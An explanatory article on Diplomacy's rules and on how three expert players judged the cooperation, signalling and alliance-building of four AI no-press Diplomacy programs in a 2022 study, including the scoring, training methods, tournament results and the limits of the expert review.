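# How experts judge cooperation and alliance-building by AI players of Diplomacy

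## The rules of Diplomacy and how players cooperate without binding agreements

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players struggle for control of Europe in the years before the First World War. Each player runs one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Before every turn the players talk, usually in private, and plan joint attacks, but nothing obliges them to do what they said they would. The game has no dice or cards, and chance only decides who gets which country, so a player's fortunes depend on what the other six choose to do.

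AI researchers took up the game for much the same reason. A chess program can become very strong by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out that this method fails once a game involves cooperation, because there may be endlessly many conventions for working together and people use only a few of them. A program can therefore cooperate well with copies of itself but very badly with humans. Its score shows how often it does well but little about what it is like as a partner, so researchers have asked expert players to read the games and judge.

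### Board, units and orders

The map has 75 provinces, on land and at sea, and 34 of them are supply centres. Each centre lets its owner keep one unit, an army or a fleet, and a player who reaches 18 centres wins outright. Every power starts with three centres except Russia, which has four, and the other 12 start neutral. In the sample game that accompanies Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the official rulebook, all 12 have an owner by the end of the second year, and from then on a power can gain a centre only by taking it from another power.

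A year consists of a spring turn and an autumn turn, and centres change hands only after the autumn one. On each turn all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. There are four orders:

- A unit that holds stays where it is. This is also the default for a unit without an order.
- A unit that moves goes to a neighbouring province. If another unit is there, the move is an attack.
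- A unit that supports stays put and adds its strength to another unit's move or defence.
- A fleet at sea that convoys carries an army from one coast to another.

All units are equally strong, only one can occupy a province, and a tie leaves every unit where it was. A unit therefore cannot push out another without support from a third, which gives up its own move for the turn. The supporting unit must be able to move to the contested province, but it need not be next to the unit it supports. Players can also support another power's unit, and that power's player cannot refuse the support.

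Suppose a Turkish army holds Bulgaria. Austria orders its army in Serbia to move there, and Russia orders its army in Rumania to support the move. The attack has a strength of two against the defence's one, so Austria takes Bulgaria and the Turkish army has to retreat or leave the board.

If Austria changes its mind and sends the Serbian army to Greece instead, but the Russian order stays the same, Russia has supported a move that nobody made. *The DPjudge Adjudication Algorithm*, which describes how the DPjudge program resolves orders, marks such a support "void", and it doesn't count as any other kind of help. Turkey keeps Bulgaria, and the Russian unit's order has no effect that turn.

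Austria's agreed attack on Bulgaria can also fail if a Turkish fleet in the Black Sea attacks Rumania, where a Russian unit is supporting Austria. The fleet cannot take Rumania with a strength of one against one, but an attack on a supporting unit cuts its support even when the attack fails. Austria then also attacks with a strength of one against one, so its attack fails. However, an attack from the province at which the support is aimed cuts the support only if it dislodges the supporting unit. If the Turkish army in Bulgaria attacked Rumania on its own, the Russian support would stand and Turkey would still lose Bulgaria.

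Both failures leave the Turkish army in Bulgaria, so they look the same on the map. In the first, the partners' orders did not fit together, while in the second they did, but an enemy disrupted them. Anyone judging cooperation therefore has to read the orders as well as the results.

### Why players need allies when only one can win

Austria starts with three of the 22 units on the board and has neighbours on nearly every side. It takes at least two units to capture a defended province, and those units can't guard home territory at the same time. An ally can support the attack and make it safe to leave the shared border thinly held. Bakhtin and colleagues call cooperation "almost essential" for victory.

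Winning takes 18 centres, more than half the board, so two allies cannot both reach it. Each knows that the other will at some point do better by turning on it, but not when. Calhamer deliberately left alliances non-binding. He wrote in *The Roots of Diplomacy* that if the rules forced players to keep to their alliances, the game would have to include "the whole of contract law", as inventors of some variants had found out.

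Players keep their alliances mostly because betrayal could hurt them later in the game. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) write in *No Press Diplomacy* that players must decide every turn whether to help or betray another player, and consider whether they will need that player later. All orders become public once the turn is resolved, so the other five players also learn of a betrayal. Players also commonly band together to stop a power that pulls ahead, and about 60% of the human games that Paquette and colleagues collected ended in draws.

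### Playing with and without messages

In full-press Diplomacy, the standard game, players exchange free-form messages before each turn. In face-to-face games, they get 30 minutes before the first turn and 15 minutes before each later one. Austria can tell Russia which order it will give and ask for the specific support it needs. It can also lie, or promise the same province to two players. The rules don't penalize lying, and players outside a conversation don't know what was said in it.

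In no-press Diplomacy, players cannot send messages, so they can communicate only through their orders. (Players also call this version gunboat, though *The Gunboat Variant* (1991) uses the word for a game between anonymous players who may still send public messages.) Players still form alliances. vDiplomacy, a site where people play the game online, advises newcomers that they can show friendly intentions by leaving a neighbour alone or by trying to support its units. A contributor to the forum thread *Is it still Diplomacy if there is no press?* also suggests building units that cannot threaten the neighbour and leaving a border empty, such as the one between Venice and Trieste.

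Some signals are pure convention. Paquette and colleagues explain that a player can propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit may enter. A Russian army in St. Petersburg can "support" a move from Paris to London. The order is impossible, but France may well read it as a suggestion to attack England. Players can't send these signals in versions of the game that accept only valid orders.

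A no-press player usually gives something up to signal cooperation, because a unit that supports another cannot move that turn. This makes the signal a little more believable than a friendly message. Matching a support to a partner's order can be hard, because a unit has 26 possible orders on average and the helper has to guess which one the partner will choose. The board often makes the guess easy, but a player who keeps guessing right has probably understood what its partner is trying to do.

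### How scoring rewards taking centres from an ally

Since so many games are drawn, a tournament or an experiment needs some way to divide the points. Under draw-size scoring all survivors share equally. The other common method, and the one that Bakhtin and colleagues mostly used, is sum-of-squares scoring. A player's share is its number of centres squared, divided by the sum of all players' squares:

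$$\text{score}_i = \frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Here $C_i$ is the number of centres that player $i$ owns. An outright winner takes everything.

Suppose three powers are left, with 17, 10 and 7 centres, and the two smaller powers are allies holding a line against the leader. The squares of the three centre counts are 289, 100 and 49, which add up to 438, so the shares are about 66%, 23% and 11%. The table shows what a single centre is worth in that position.

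| What happens | Centres | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17, 10, 7 | 66.0%, 22.8%, 11.2% |
| The second power takes a centre from its ally | 17, 11, 6 | 64.8%, 27.1%, 8.1% |
| The second power takes a centre from the leader | 16, 11, 7 | 60.1%, 28.4%, 11.5% |
| The third power takes a centre from the leader | 16, 10, 8 | 61.0%, 23.8%, 15.2% |
| The leader takes a centre from anyone | 18 for the leader | 100%, 0%, 0% |

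Robbing the ally gains the second power more than four points. Under draw-size scoring it would gain nothing, since all three powers would still get a third each. Attacking the leader gains slightly more, but an ally who has left its border open is easier to attack than a leader with 17 units. The last row shows why the second power might hold back. If the allies' quarrel lets the leader win, both end up with nothing. That threat weakens near the end of the game, because on the final turn the ally cannot retaliate and the leader may have no time left to take advantage.

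The incentive to take another centre is stronger for the leading powers. *Tournament Scoring* (2020), part of a series on a Diplomacy blog, describes a draw with 12, 9, 8 and 5 centres, in which the leader gets about 46% of the points. Taking one centre from the second-placed power raises that to 52%. If points were proportional to centres, the same capture would add three percentage points instead of more than six.

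Players disagree about whether this is good for the game. One complains in *Moderate scoring systems* that strong powers get a "huge incentive" to fight over centres of no strategic value, while a power with one or two centres has almost no reason to keep playing. Another defends the formula in the discussion that teccles opened in *Scoring systems* (2020), noting that it gives everyone a reason to want the leader to lose centres, even when a third party takes them. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the second power gains a point without doing anything.

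This makes an AI player harder to judge. A program trained to maximise this score may attack an ally late in the game because that is the correct play, but the attack can also make people unwilling to work with it.

### Signals, alliances, matched supports and commitments

Expert players consider four things when they judge how well someone cooperates. These are easy to confuse because they tend to occur together in a good partnership.

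A signalling move is an order that a player gives at least partly to show another player what it intends. On the first turn, Italy might order its army in Venice to support the Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste. Nobody is likely to attack Trieste that early, so the support has hardly any military use, and Austria will take it as an offer of peace. Austria may still respond by marching into Venice, so a clear signal does not guarantee an alliance. If the Italian army had simply held in Venice, Austria could not have taken that as a signal, because a unit also holds when its player forgets to give it an order.

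An alliance takes longer to establish because it is a pattern over several turns in which two powers both leave each other alone and help each other advance. Italy and Austria may avoid fighting over Venice and Trieste for five years while Italy is busy with France and Austria with Russia, but if neither helps the other, they are at peace rather than allied. Austria and Russia in the Balkan example come closer to an alliance, provided the help goes both ways, as when Russia supports Austria into Bulgaria and a year later the Austrian army in Bulgaria supports a Russian fleet from the Black Sea into Constantinople.

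Support is matched when the other power's unit was actually given the order being supported. In the rulebook's sample game, for example, Austria and Turkey both try to enter Serbia in autumn 1901 and block each other. A year later the Austrian army, by then in Serbia, supports a Turkish army from Bulgaria into Rumania, the move Turkey ordered. One matched support after a year of friction may be the start of an alliance, but it is not enough to make one.

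Support need not be friendly. Wizards of the Coast gives an example in which Austria orders two armies, from Serbia and Vienna, into Budapest, intending them to block each other so that two units can cover three provinces. Russia supports the army from Serbia, so it moves into Budapest against Austria's wishes and leaves Serbia empty. Players can also be excellent allies without supporting each other's units. England and Turkey, for example, can attack Russia from opposite ends of the map for years, each drawing defenders away from the other.

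A commitment is a course of action that a player has promised or has led a partner to expect by its earlier orders. Enemies make commitments too. For example, France and Germany, at war elsewhere, may agree to stay out of Burgundy for one season and both keep their word. Broken commitments are just as common. In one of the rulebook's diagrams, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia. Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin behind it. The Russian army holds instead, so both German moves fail.

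A player's commitments are harder to identify when players can't send messages. If Russia supports Austria's attacks for three turns and then attacks the Austrian army in Bulgaria, players would call this a stab. Russia promised nothing, but Austria had good reason to think of it as an ally. The case is less clear if Russia instead stops supporting Austria and sends its army north, and Austria's next attack fails without that support. Whether Russia has broken a commitment then depends on how much help Austria was entitled to expect after three turns of support, and experienced players could disagree about that.

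## Three experts review four AI players without knowing which is which

In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues had three experienced players judge four AI players of no-press Diplomacy from records of games the programs had played against people. The experts did not know which program was which. They disagreed sharply about Diplodocus-Low, which one judged "Exceptional" and another "Very weak". Yet when asked which program they would like to cooperate with, all three chose either Diplodocus-Low or a related version, Diplodocus-High, over the other two programs, BRBot and DORA.

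### How the four programs learned to play

Bakhtin and colleagues first trained an imitation policy, a model that predicts which orders a human would give in any position. They trained it on roughly 46,000 games that people played online at webdiplomacy.net. They used only the orders of players in the top half of the ratings and left out turns on which somebody had run out of time. BRBot and both versions of Diplodocus build on this model, but DORA doesn't.

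*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes how DORA started from random play and improved by playing against copies of itself. On each turn, one neural network proposes a few dozen plausible sets of orders for every power, and another estimates each power's expected score in the resulting positions. The program then looks for an approximate equilibrium, in which no power could expect to gain by changing only its own orders, and both networks learn from the result. It also tries small changes to promising orders, to find good orders that the first network did not propose.

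DORA beat top human players in a two-player variant, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, a program that Gray, Lerer and colleagues built from human games in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020). DORA scored 11%, less than an even share of 14.3%. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Even DORAs from two separate training runs did badly together, each scoring less than 8% when it was alone among six copies of the other. Each training run may produce its own habits, such as which of two allies attacks and which supports, and nothing moves those habits towards human ones.

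BRBot learned to do as well as possible against the imitation policy. In each of its training games, one player simply maximised its score while the other six ordered what the model predicted a human would order. BRBot therefore practised against opponents whose habits never changed, whatever it did to them. (An earlier program by Gray and colleagues has the same name, but it only looked for the best reply on the current turn.)

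Diplodocus combines the two aims of scoring well and playing in a human way. Each player in its training games tries to maximise

$$\tilde{u}_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, which gives a probability to every set of orders it might choose, and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of the other players. The score that the player can expect is $u_i$, and $\tau_i$ is the imitation policy. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

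$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The player's departure from human play is zero if it chooses exactly as the imitation policy would, and large if it often gives orders that humans almost never give. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily this departure is penalized.

Suppose humans in some position choose orders A nine times out of ten and orders B once, although B is worth two percentage points more in expected score. If the other players' policies are fixed, the best policy under this formula gives each option a probability proportional to $\tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. With a weight of 0.1, the program chooses B about 12% of the time, hardly more often than humans do. With a weight of 0.01 it chooses B 45% of the time, and with 0.001 practically always. A high weight therefore keeps the program close to human play unless a lot is at stake,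 while a low weight lets it take even a small gain. In these terms, BRBot trained with a weight of zero for itself and a practically infinite one for everyone else. (A list of settings in the appendix has these the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

For Diplodocus-High, Bakhtin and colleagues drew the players' weights at random from 0.01 and 0.1, so all seven stayed fairly close to human play throughout training. The program's score rose a lot, and it still predicted humans' orders well in about 630 games kept out of its training data. DORA, by contrast, drifted further from human play the longer it trained.

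Diplodocus-Low used weights of 0.0001 and 0.1, so the training games mixed nearly human play with play that human habits barely influenced.

The names are a little misleading because they refer only to training. When choosing their own orders in games, both versions used a weight of 0.0001 on every turn except the first, when they used 0.01 to get more varied and human-like openings. When predicting the other players, both allowed for weights between 0.0001 and 0.1. Diplodocus-High could therefore depart from human play as much as Diplodocus-Low, but it had trained with more human-like players.

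### The tournament behind the review

The games came from a 200-game tournament in which each program played 50 games, always alone among six humans. Everyone was anonymous, and the players knew that each game included one program but not which power it was playing. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. The organisers paid them by the hour regardless of their results, to give them less reason to collude. Each turn lasted five minutes.

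The organisers had games end at random to keep them to a few hours, which also meant that no player could wait for a known final turn to attack an ally safely. Each game had a 20% chance of stopping at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, and a 40% chance from 1913. A game without a winner or an agreed draw had about a 41% chance of continuing past the start of 1912. The players knew these odds, and the programs had trained with them. But the contractor running the tournament did not follow the odds at first, and ended too many of the first 80 or so games between 1909 and 1911. The researchers corrected this once they noticed.

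The table gives the results, with standard errors. The Elo rating estimates a player's strength, taking into account how good its opponents were and which powers it was given, since the powers are unequal. The ratings imply that, among seven equally good players, France would score about 20% and England about 11%. The last column comes from a separate test of 1,000 games per program, with opponents drawn from a pool of eight other AI players.

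| AI player | Average score against humans | Elo rating | Elo rank among 43 participants | Average score against other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 181 | 1 | 28% ± 1% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 152 | 3 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 119 | 6 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | −20 | 32 | 13% ± 1% |

The ranking covers participants who played at least five games. The human in second place averaged 25% over 13 games. Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played two games and the other only one.

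Fifty games is a small sample for a game as variable as Diplomacy. Diplodocus-High finished four points ahead of BRBot, with a standard error of nearly six. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these results alone do not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. The games against other programs separated the two by about ten points, but did not test how people respond to each program's signals. DORA was much more clearly weaker than Diplodocus-High, finishing 14 points behind it with a standard error of five.

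### What the experts read and answered

Anonymity kept players from ganging up on the program, but it also kept them from using what they knew of each other's styles to decide whom to trust, as people who play each other regularly do. Bakhtin and colleagues give this limitation as their reason for asking experts to review the games.

Each expert received 28 games, seven by each program (one for each power). No two experts read the same game, so together they covered 84 of the 200 games, or 21 of each program's 50. The experts knew they were judging AI players, but the programs appeared only as Agent1 to Agent4, and the researchers hid usernames and dates that could have identified them.

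The experts answered two questions about each program, one on its overall strength and one on its ability to cooperate. They then compared all four, saying which was the strongest, which was the most human-like or bot-like, and which they would like to cooperate with. They answered in their own words, with no rating scale and no definition of "cooperate".

Their verdicts on cooperation were as follows. Words in quotation marks are the experts' own, and the rest is a summary.

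| AI player | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Makes an effort, but misjudges what humans will do | "Poor"; picks fights and gives potential allies little useful help | "Middling to Poor"; a few good supports, but often bad ones |
| BRBot | Able to signal and work together, but overdoes it with everyone | "Poor"; its supports seem random | "Poor"; tends to give its partner the upper hand |
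| Diplodocus-High | "Low"; puts little effort into it | "Very strong" in the game as Turkey, but self-defeating fights in others | "Good"; matches supports, but often courts a player who is attacking it |
| Diplodocus-Low | "Pretty good"; signals and supports a lot, but reconsiders its alliances too often | "Poor"; many meaningless supports | "Good"; signals clearly and matches supports well |

When they compared the programs, they made these choices:

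| Question | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Most human-like | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |
| Preferred partner | Diplodocus-Low | Diplodocus-High | Diplodocus-Low |

Bakhtin and colleagues report in the main text of their paper that all three experts picked a version of Diplodocus both as the strongest program and as the one they would most like to cooperate with. This is accurate, but the experts agreed less than it suggests. Two of the four programs were versions of Diplodocus, so three people choosing a partner at random would all pick one of them one time in eight. The experts' fuller answers are also more mixed. Expert 1 ranked BRBot slightly above Diplodocus-High in strength. Expert 2 called Diplodocus-Low "Very weak" and used the same words for DORA, but called BRBot only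 "fairly weak". Only Expert 3 placed both versions of Diplodocus above both of the other programs.

The experts agreed most about DORA. All three criticised its playing strength and found little to praise in its cooperation beyond the occasional useful support.

### Why the experts may have disagreed about Diplodocus-Low

Expert 1 admired Diplodocus-Low for its tactics, its sense of direction and its recoveries from positions that looked lost. Expert 2 thought it left its own territory exposed while sending units on "questionable adventures", most of which failed. Expert 1 also liked its cooperation best of the four by a considerable margin, whereas Expert 2 thought it failed to give support when support would have helped.

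The two experts may have reached opposite verdicts because they had different standards, or because the program played well in Expert 1's seven games and badly in Expert 2's. Their answers fit both explanations equally well because they had no games in common. If both experts had read the same games, that would have ruled out the second explanation.

Luck can greatly affect an average over seven games. A standard error of four points over 50 games implies that scores typically vary by about 28 points in single games and that seven-game averages vary by about 11. The difference between two such averages would typically be about 15 points. Diplodocus-Low could easily have averaged 34% in one expert's games and 19% in another's without playing any differently, a larger gap than the one between Diplodocus-High and DORA in the whole tournament. Giving each expert one game per power removes only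 a small part of the luck, because the starting power accounts for just a few points.

An earlier review shows how much one judge's opinion of a program can vary. Gray and colleagues published comments on SearchBot's games by Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion of Diplomacy. He knew which player was the program, and he marked six of the games out of ten: 9, 3, 5, 7, 2 and 10. He called its play as England "superb" but thought its strategy as France was terrible and had helped another player win. Some of the variation may have come from the researchers' continued improvements to the program during the three months it played. They also selected interesting games, which probably made the marks more extreme. Still, two people who each read three of these games might well have reached opposite conclusions about how good SearchBot was.

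The answers suggest that taste also played a part. Expert 1 also noticed that Diplodocus-Low took big risks, and thought it "goes for broke a bit too much" for tournament play, especially in its game as Austria. Both experts may have seen the same boldness, which Expert 1 mostly enjoyed and Expert 2 mostly considered reckless. Their preferences seem to have reversed with Diplodocus-High. Expert 2 praised its discipline, including how it left a weak ally alone when it could easily have taken that ally's centres, while Expert 1 called it "practical" and "boring". This is only a plausible reading, because Expert 2 may simply have received games in which the risks went wrong.

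Some overlap would have helped settle the question. If all three experts had read the same two games by each program, plus five that the other experts did not read, each would still have read 28 games. The review would have covered 17 games per program instead of 21, but the shared games would have shown how far the experts differed in their judgments. The researchers chose to cover more games, which gives a broader picture of each program but makes disagreements between the experts difficult to interpret.

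Some of the disagreements are also about facts. Expert 3 wrote that Diplodocus-Low matched its supports with its allies well, while Expert 2 saw plenty of meaningless supports. The game records show whether a support matched an ally's order, so anyone with the records could count the matched supports in each expert's games. It is harder to count how many unmatched supports were still sensible signals.

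### How the verdicts compare with the scores

Experts 2 and 3 both called BRBot's cooperation "Poor", but BRBot averaged a 23% share, nearly as much as the two versions of Diplodocus. The six humans in its games must have averaged about 13% each, since the shares in every game add up to 100%. Part of the explanation may be that a player can gain centres without having a good partner. Expert 2 noticed that BRBot mostly succeeded when its neighbours made severe mistakes, which fits its training, since it was rewarded for exploiting predictable human play. It did less well against the pool of other programs, all of which searched for good orders and didn't just copy people. That also fits a player that relies on opponents' mistakes, although the two groups of opponents differ in many other ways.

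Diplodocus-High's results also suggest that a program can score well without cooperating well. It had the highest average score of the four programs, but Expert 1 considered its ability to cooperate low and named it the program they would least like to work with. Expert 1 added that many great gunboat players play this way, and predicted that the style would not work in games with messages. If Expert 1 is right, a no-press score is a particularly bad guide to how good a partner a program would be in full-press Diplomacy.

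The other experts' judgments fit the scores somewhat better. Expert 3 rated the cooperation of both versions of Diplodocus as good and that of BRBot and DORA as poor or nearly poor. This matches the order of the scores, except that BRBot scored far more than DORA. Expert 2 preferred the top-scoring program. Diplodocus-Low scored only a point less, but Expert 2 rated its cooperation no higher than DORA's. Four programs are too few to show how closely cooperation and score are related, especially when the top three scores are within each other's margins of error.

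DORA's score shows that the experts had demanding standards. All three thought it was a weak player, and Expert 1 would have loved to share a board with it because that would greatly improve the expert's own chances of winning. Yet DORA averaged 13%, only slightly below the average of about 14.5% for the humans in its games. An expert would presumably have judged many of those humans harshly too.

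### What else may have shaped the answers

The researchers hid the programs' names but not how their games turned out. Expert 1 wrote that BRBot felt like a better-than-average human but that "the results indicate that it performs at a higher level". These may be the results of the seven games in the packet or of the whole tournament, but either way the expert used some knowledge of the outcomes to correct a first impression. Expert 1 also cited Diplodocus-Low's "great results" to support the verdict on its strength.

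Knowing how a game ended helps experts judge a player's strength, but it can distort their judgment of cooperation. If Austria leaves its border with Italy open, its orders look like a well-judged offer of alliance if Italy stays out and naive if Italy invades, although Austria had the same information in both cases when it gave them. The researchers could have limited this effect by having the experts judge the signals in each game up to 1905, for example, before seeing how it ended.

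The experts' overall impressions may also have carried over from one question to the next. All three chose the same program as the strongest and as their preferred partner, and Experts 2 and 3 also chose it as the most human-like. The best players may be the best partners, but an expert who enjoyed a program's play may have favored it on every question, so the answers to the three questions aren't independent evidence.

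An expert's preferred partner was also not always the most cooperative one. Expert 1 chose Diplodocus-Low partly because the two of them would "vibe" and partly because it seemed predictable about when it would change allies, which a human could exploit. Expert 3 found Diplodocus-High strong but less interesting to play with, because it stuck to its favourite alliance even when the other player was unwilling, and its neighbours had little chance to change its mind. These are good reasons to prefer a partner in Diplomacy, but some have more to do with winning or having fun than with reliability.

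There were only three judges, so if either Expert 1 or Expert 3 had preferred Diplodocus-High, it would have been the majority's choice of partner. Bakhtin and colleagues do not name the experts or explain how they chose them, so readers cannot tell whether the experts' tastes are typical of strong players. They also do not explain how they picked the seven games for each expert. Where Expert 1 mentions two BRBot games, the footnotes contain only the words "DOUBLE BLIND", apparently left over from a version prepared for anonymous peer review. This makes the comments harder to check than Goff's, which come with links to the games. However, Goff judged only one program and knew which player it was, and Gray and colleagues presented his comments as anecdotal. The 2022 review compared four programs without revealing their names and gave each one the same mix of powers.

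The experts' preference for human-like play is harder to interpret. Expert 3 praised Diplodocus-Low for signalling alliances "in very human ways", and Expert 1 called its teamwork "both effective and quite human". Human-likeness is partly a fair standard in no-press Diplomacy, because a signal only works if the other player recognises it, and people recognise the signals that other people use. DORA had trouble with partners from outside its own training run, which did not share its habits. However, a program could help its partner in ways that no human would think of, and an expert might mistake that help for a blunder. Human-like play can also be uncooperative. Expert 1 chose Diplodocus-High as the most human-like of the four ("A boring human, but a human nonetheless") but was least keen to work with it.

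## What experts look for in signals, alliances, supports and kept commitments

Bakhtin and colleagues gave the three experts no written scoring guide, so readers have to infer what the experts meant by good cooperation from their remarks. Expert 3 came closest to stating a standard, praising Diplodocus-Low for clear signalling builds, accurate support of an ally's moves "where it makes sense", and otherwise supporting the ally's units to hold. The other two mostly reacted to particular games. Advice that experienced players give each other fills some of the gaps, but the resulting account is probably tidier than anything the experts had in mind.

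### Signals that make an attack harder

A friendly order is easier to believe if it makes it harder for the sender to attack. The table compares four conventional signals by how soon the unit involved could attack one of the other power's home centres (the centres that power started with).

| Signal | Example | Earliest attack by that unit |
|---|---|---|
| Support-hold | An Italian army in Venice supports the Austrian fleet in Trieste to stay where it is | Next turn (Trieste) |
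| Self-standoff | France orders armies from both Paris and Marseilles into Burgundy, so that they block each other and keep it empty | Second turn (Munich) |
| Withdrawal | A Russian army goes back from Warsaw to Moscow | Third turn (Vienna, Budapest, Berlin or Munich) |
| Unthreatening build | Germany builds a fleet in Kiel instead of an army in Munich | Fourth turn (Brest) |

A support-hold is easy to give and easy to withdraw. The unit giving it must be close enough to attack the unit it supports. If Italy supports an Austrian unit to hold, Austria learns that Italy left it alone this turn and wanted Austria to notice, but learns little about what Italy will do next turn.

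By ordering a self-standoff in Burgundy, France proposes that neither it nor Germany enter the province, and also keeps the German army in Munich out for one turn. The standoff ties up two of France's three units, which it usually needs elsewhere the next turn to take Spain or Belgium. After that, Burgundy stays empty only if Germany understood the proposal and agrees with it.

Builds are slower signals. A player with more centres than units after the autumn turn may build armies or fleets in vacant home centres, and the neighbours work out where each new unit can go. In the forum thread *Interesting Gunboat Game*, Russia's player describes seeing Turkey build an army in Smyrna in the winter of 1902 and correctly taking it as preparation for a move to Armenia and then an attack on Sevastopol. A fleet in Smyrna could have moved into the Mediterranean, and would have worried Italy or Austria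 instead.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who has often faced Diplodocus, describes a friendlier example in Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. When Diplodocus played Germany, it built mainly fleets early on, although Germany is traditionally a land power, and sent them to Scandinavia. This left its border with France weakly defended. Most French players had a chance to attack and did not take it, in Zijlstra's view because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. (Zijlstra is not a detached observer. He helped Meta develop Cicero, a program that plays the full game with messages, and is a co-author of the paper about it by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022).)

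Players also signal through orders even when they can send messages. In *Ghost Rating Challenge*, a thread about a game with messages, a commentator noticed that Germany had supported an English move out of London that only Germany could have contested. The move didn't need support, so the commentator took it as a "gunboat-style" offer of alliance. But on the same turn Germany let Russia into Sweden, which England would have resented. The commentator thought this gave Germany a way to deny that it had taken England's side, which a judge could not have seen from the support alone.

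### The Russian army that went home

Expert 1 thought that BRBot overdid its signals, but called one of them "exceptional". As Russia, BRBot moved an army from Warsaw to Moscow in the autumn of 1901. The expert did not explain why this signal was so good, but the map suggests a reason.

Warsaw, in western Russia, borders Galicia, from which an army can attack Vienna or Budapest, and Silesia and Prussia, from which it can attack Germany. Austria and Russia often both order an army into Galicia in the first spring and block each other. Austria then has to guess whether Russia was defending itself or planning an invasion. A Russian army that stays in Warsaw doesn't settle the question, because it can try Galicia again next turn.

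Once the army is in Moscow, it can't reach Galicia before the autumn of 1902. Austria can safely send its army south against Turkey or west against Italy for at least one turn, and Germany can stop worrying about Silesia. Russia gives up little chance of conquest, because no neutral centre is within one move of Warsaw, but it takes a risk. If an Austrian or German army is already next to Warsaw, it can move in that same autumn and take the centre.

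The withdrawal is also a signal to only some of Russia's neighbours. Moscow borders St. Petersburg and Sevastopol, the centres that England and Turkey are most likely to attack, so England and Turkey have no reason to feel reassured. Austria can therefore tell that Russia has chosen between its neighbours.

Russia may instead have just wanted an army to guard the middle of the country, since its other army must have left Moscow for the move to succeed. The winter builds would help to settle this. If Russia gains a centre and builds a new army in the now vacant Warsaw, Austria faces the same threat as before with another army behind it. If Russia builds a fleet in Sevastopol, the withdrawal looks much more like an offer to join forces against Turkey.

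Signals of this kind can be too generous. In *Gunboat Strategies*, a discussion that YanksFan47 opened in 2018, the player swordsman3003 warns that people who weaken their own position with senseless moves tend to become early targets. A cautious Austria may read an empty Warsaw as a peace offer, but a more ambitious one may see an opportunity. Whether the move deserved Expert 1's praise therefore depends partly on who was playing Austria, information unavailable to BRBot.

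### An ally who is willing and useful

A signal has to go to a player who might accept it. Expert 3 praised Diplodocus-Low because it "generally chooses the correct allies", and criticised Diplodocus-High for trying to win over players who were attacking it. The expert seems to have wanted the AI to choose allies who could help and whose orders showed some interest in doing so.

How useful a support is depends largely on the map and on who is fighting whom. England often has to choose early, once it holds Norway, which neighbor to support. A contributor to the thread *Gunboat Strategy* points out that the unit in Norway can either support a Russian unit in Sweden to hold, which keeps Russia quiet for a while, or help Germany into Sweden and so build an alliance against France.

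Willingness is harder to read. In the thread *A Diplomystery* (2020), an observer tried to follow the alliances in a no-press tournament game that lasted until 1934. The observer classified each power's conduct towards each other power as attacking, waiting to attack, moving away, or helping. The middle two are easily confused because neither involves fighting, and a judge who only recorded whether two powers were fighting would treat both as peace. An army that stays in Warsaw for three turns may be waiting to attack, whereas one that goes to Moscow is moving away.

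Experienced players mostly recommend patience. In YanksFan47's thread, a player called President Eden says beginners often mistake "no press" for "no diplomacy" and just attack somebody. Eden advises players who don't know exactly what they want to make neutral opening moves, wait until about 1902 for others to commit themselves, and then choose. Another contributor suggests letting two neighbours go to war and helping the one that suits you better. Zijlstra says people learn from experience to hang back, see who appears friendliest and side with that player. A player who waits can adapt easily when a neighbour refuses to cooperate, because they have not yet given up much.

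According to Zijlstra, Diplodocus committed itself to one alliance from the outset by sending its fleets north and leaving its border with France weak, which gave France a strong reason to accept the alliance. This got very good results. Zijlstra suspects that experienced players, himself included, would raise their average score by copying it, but he plays only a scaled-down version because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

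Expert 3 complained that Diplodocus-High kept proposing an alliance after the other player had declined it. Persisting after a clear refusal is hard to defend, but a program that commits early will sometimes choose an unwilling partner, and it will look stubborn in those games even if committing early improves its results on average. An expert who reads seven games and prefers consistent results may mark the program down for a gamble that was worth taking.

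### Supports that fit the ally's orders

President Eden considers predicting other players' orders the hardest and most important skill in gunboat, and describes it as being able to "play everyone's turn at once". Swordsman3003 notes that strong moves are often predictable because good players share ideas about what is strong, so an ally who makes sensible, recognisable moves is easier to predict and help.

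When a player is unsure what an ally's unit will do, Expert 3's advice amounts to supporting that unit to hold. Suppose Russia has an army in Rumania and wants to help the Austrian army in Serbia. Russia thinks there is a 40% chance that the Austrian army will stay put and a 20% chance each that it will go to Bulgaria, Greece or Albania. Support for an attack on Bulgaria would then match Austria's order 20% of the time, and a support-hold would match it 40% of the time. The support-hold works whether Austria orders the army to hold or to support another unit. If Turkey's position makes an attack on Bulgaria the obvious move, and Russia puts its probability at 80%, Russia should support the attack.

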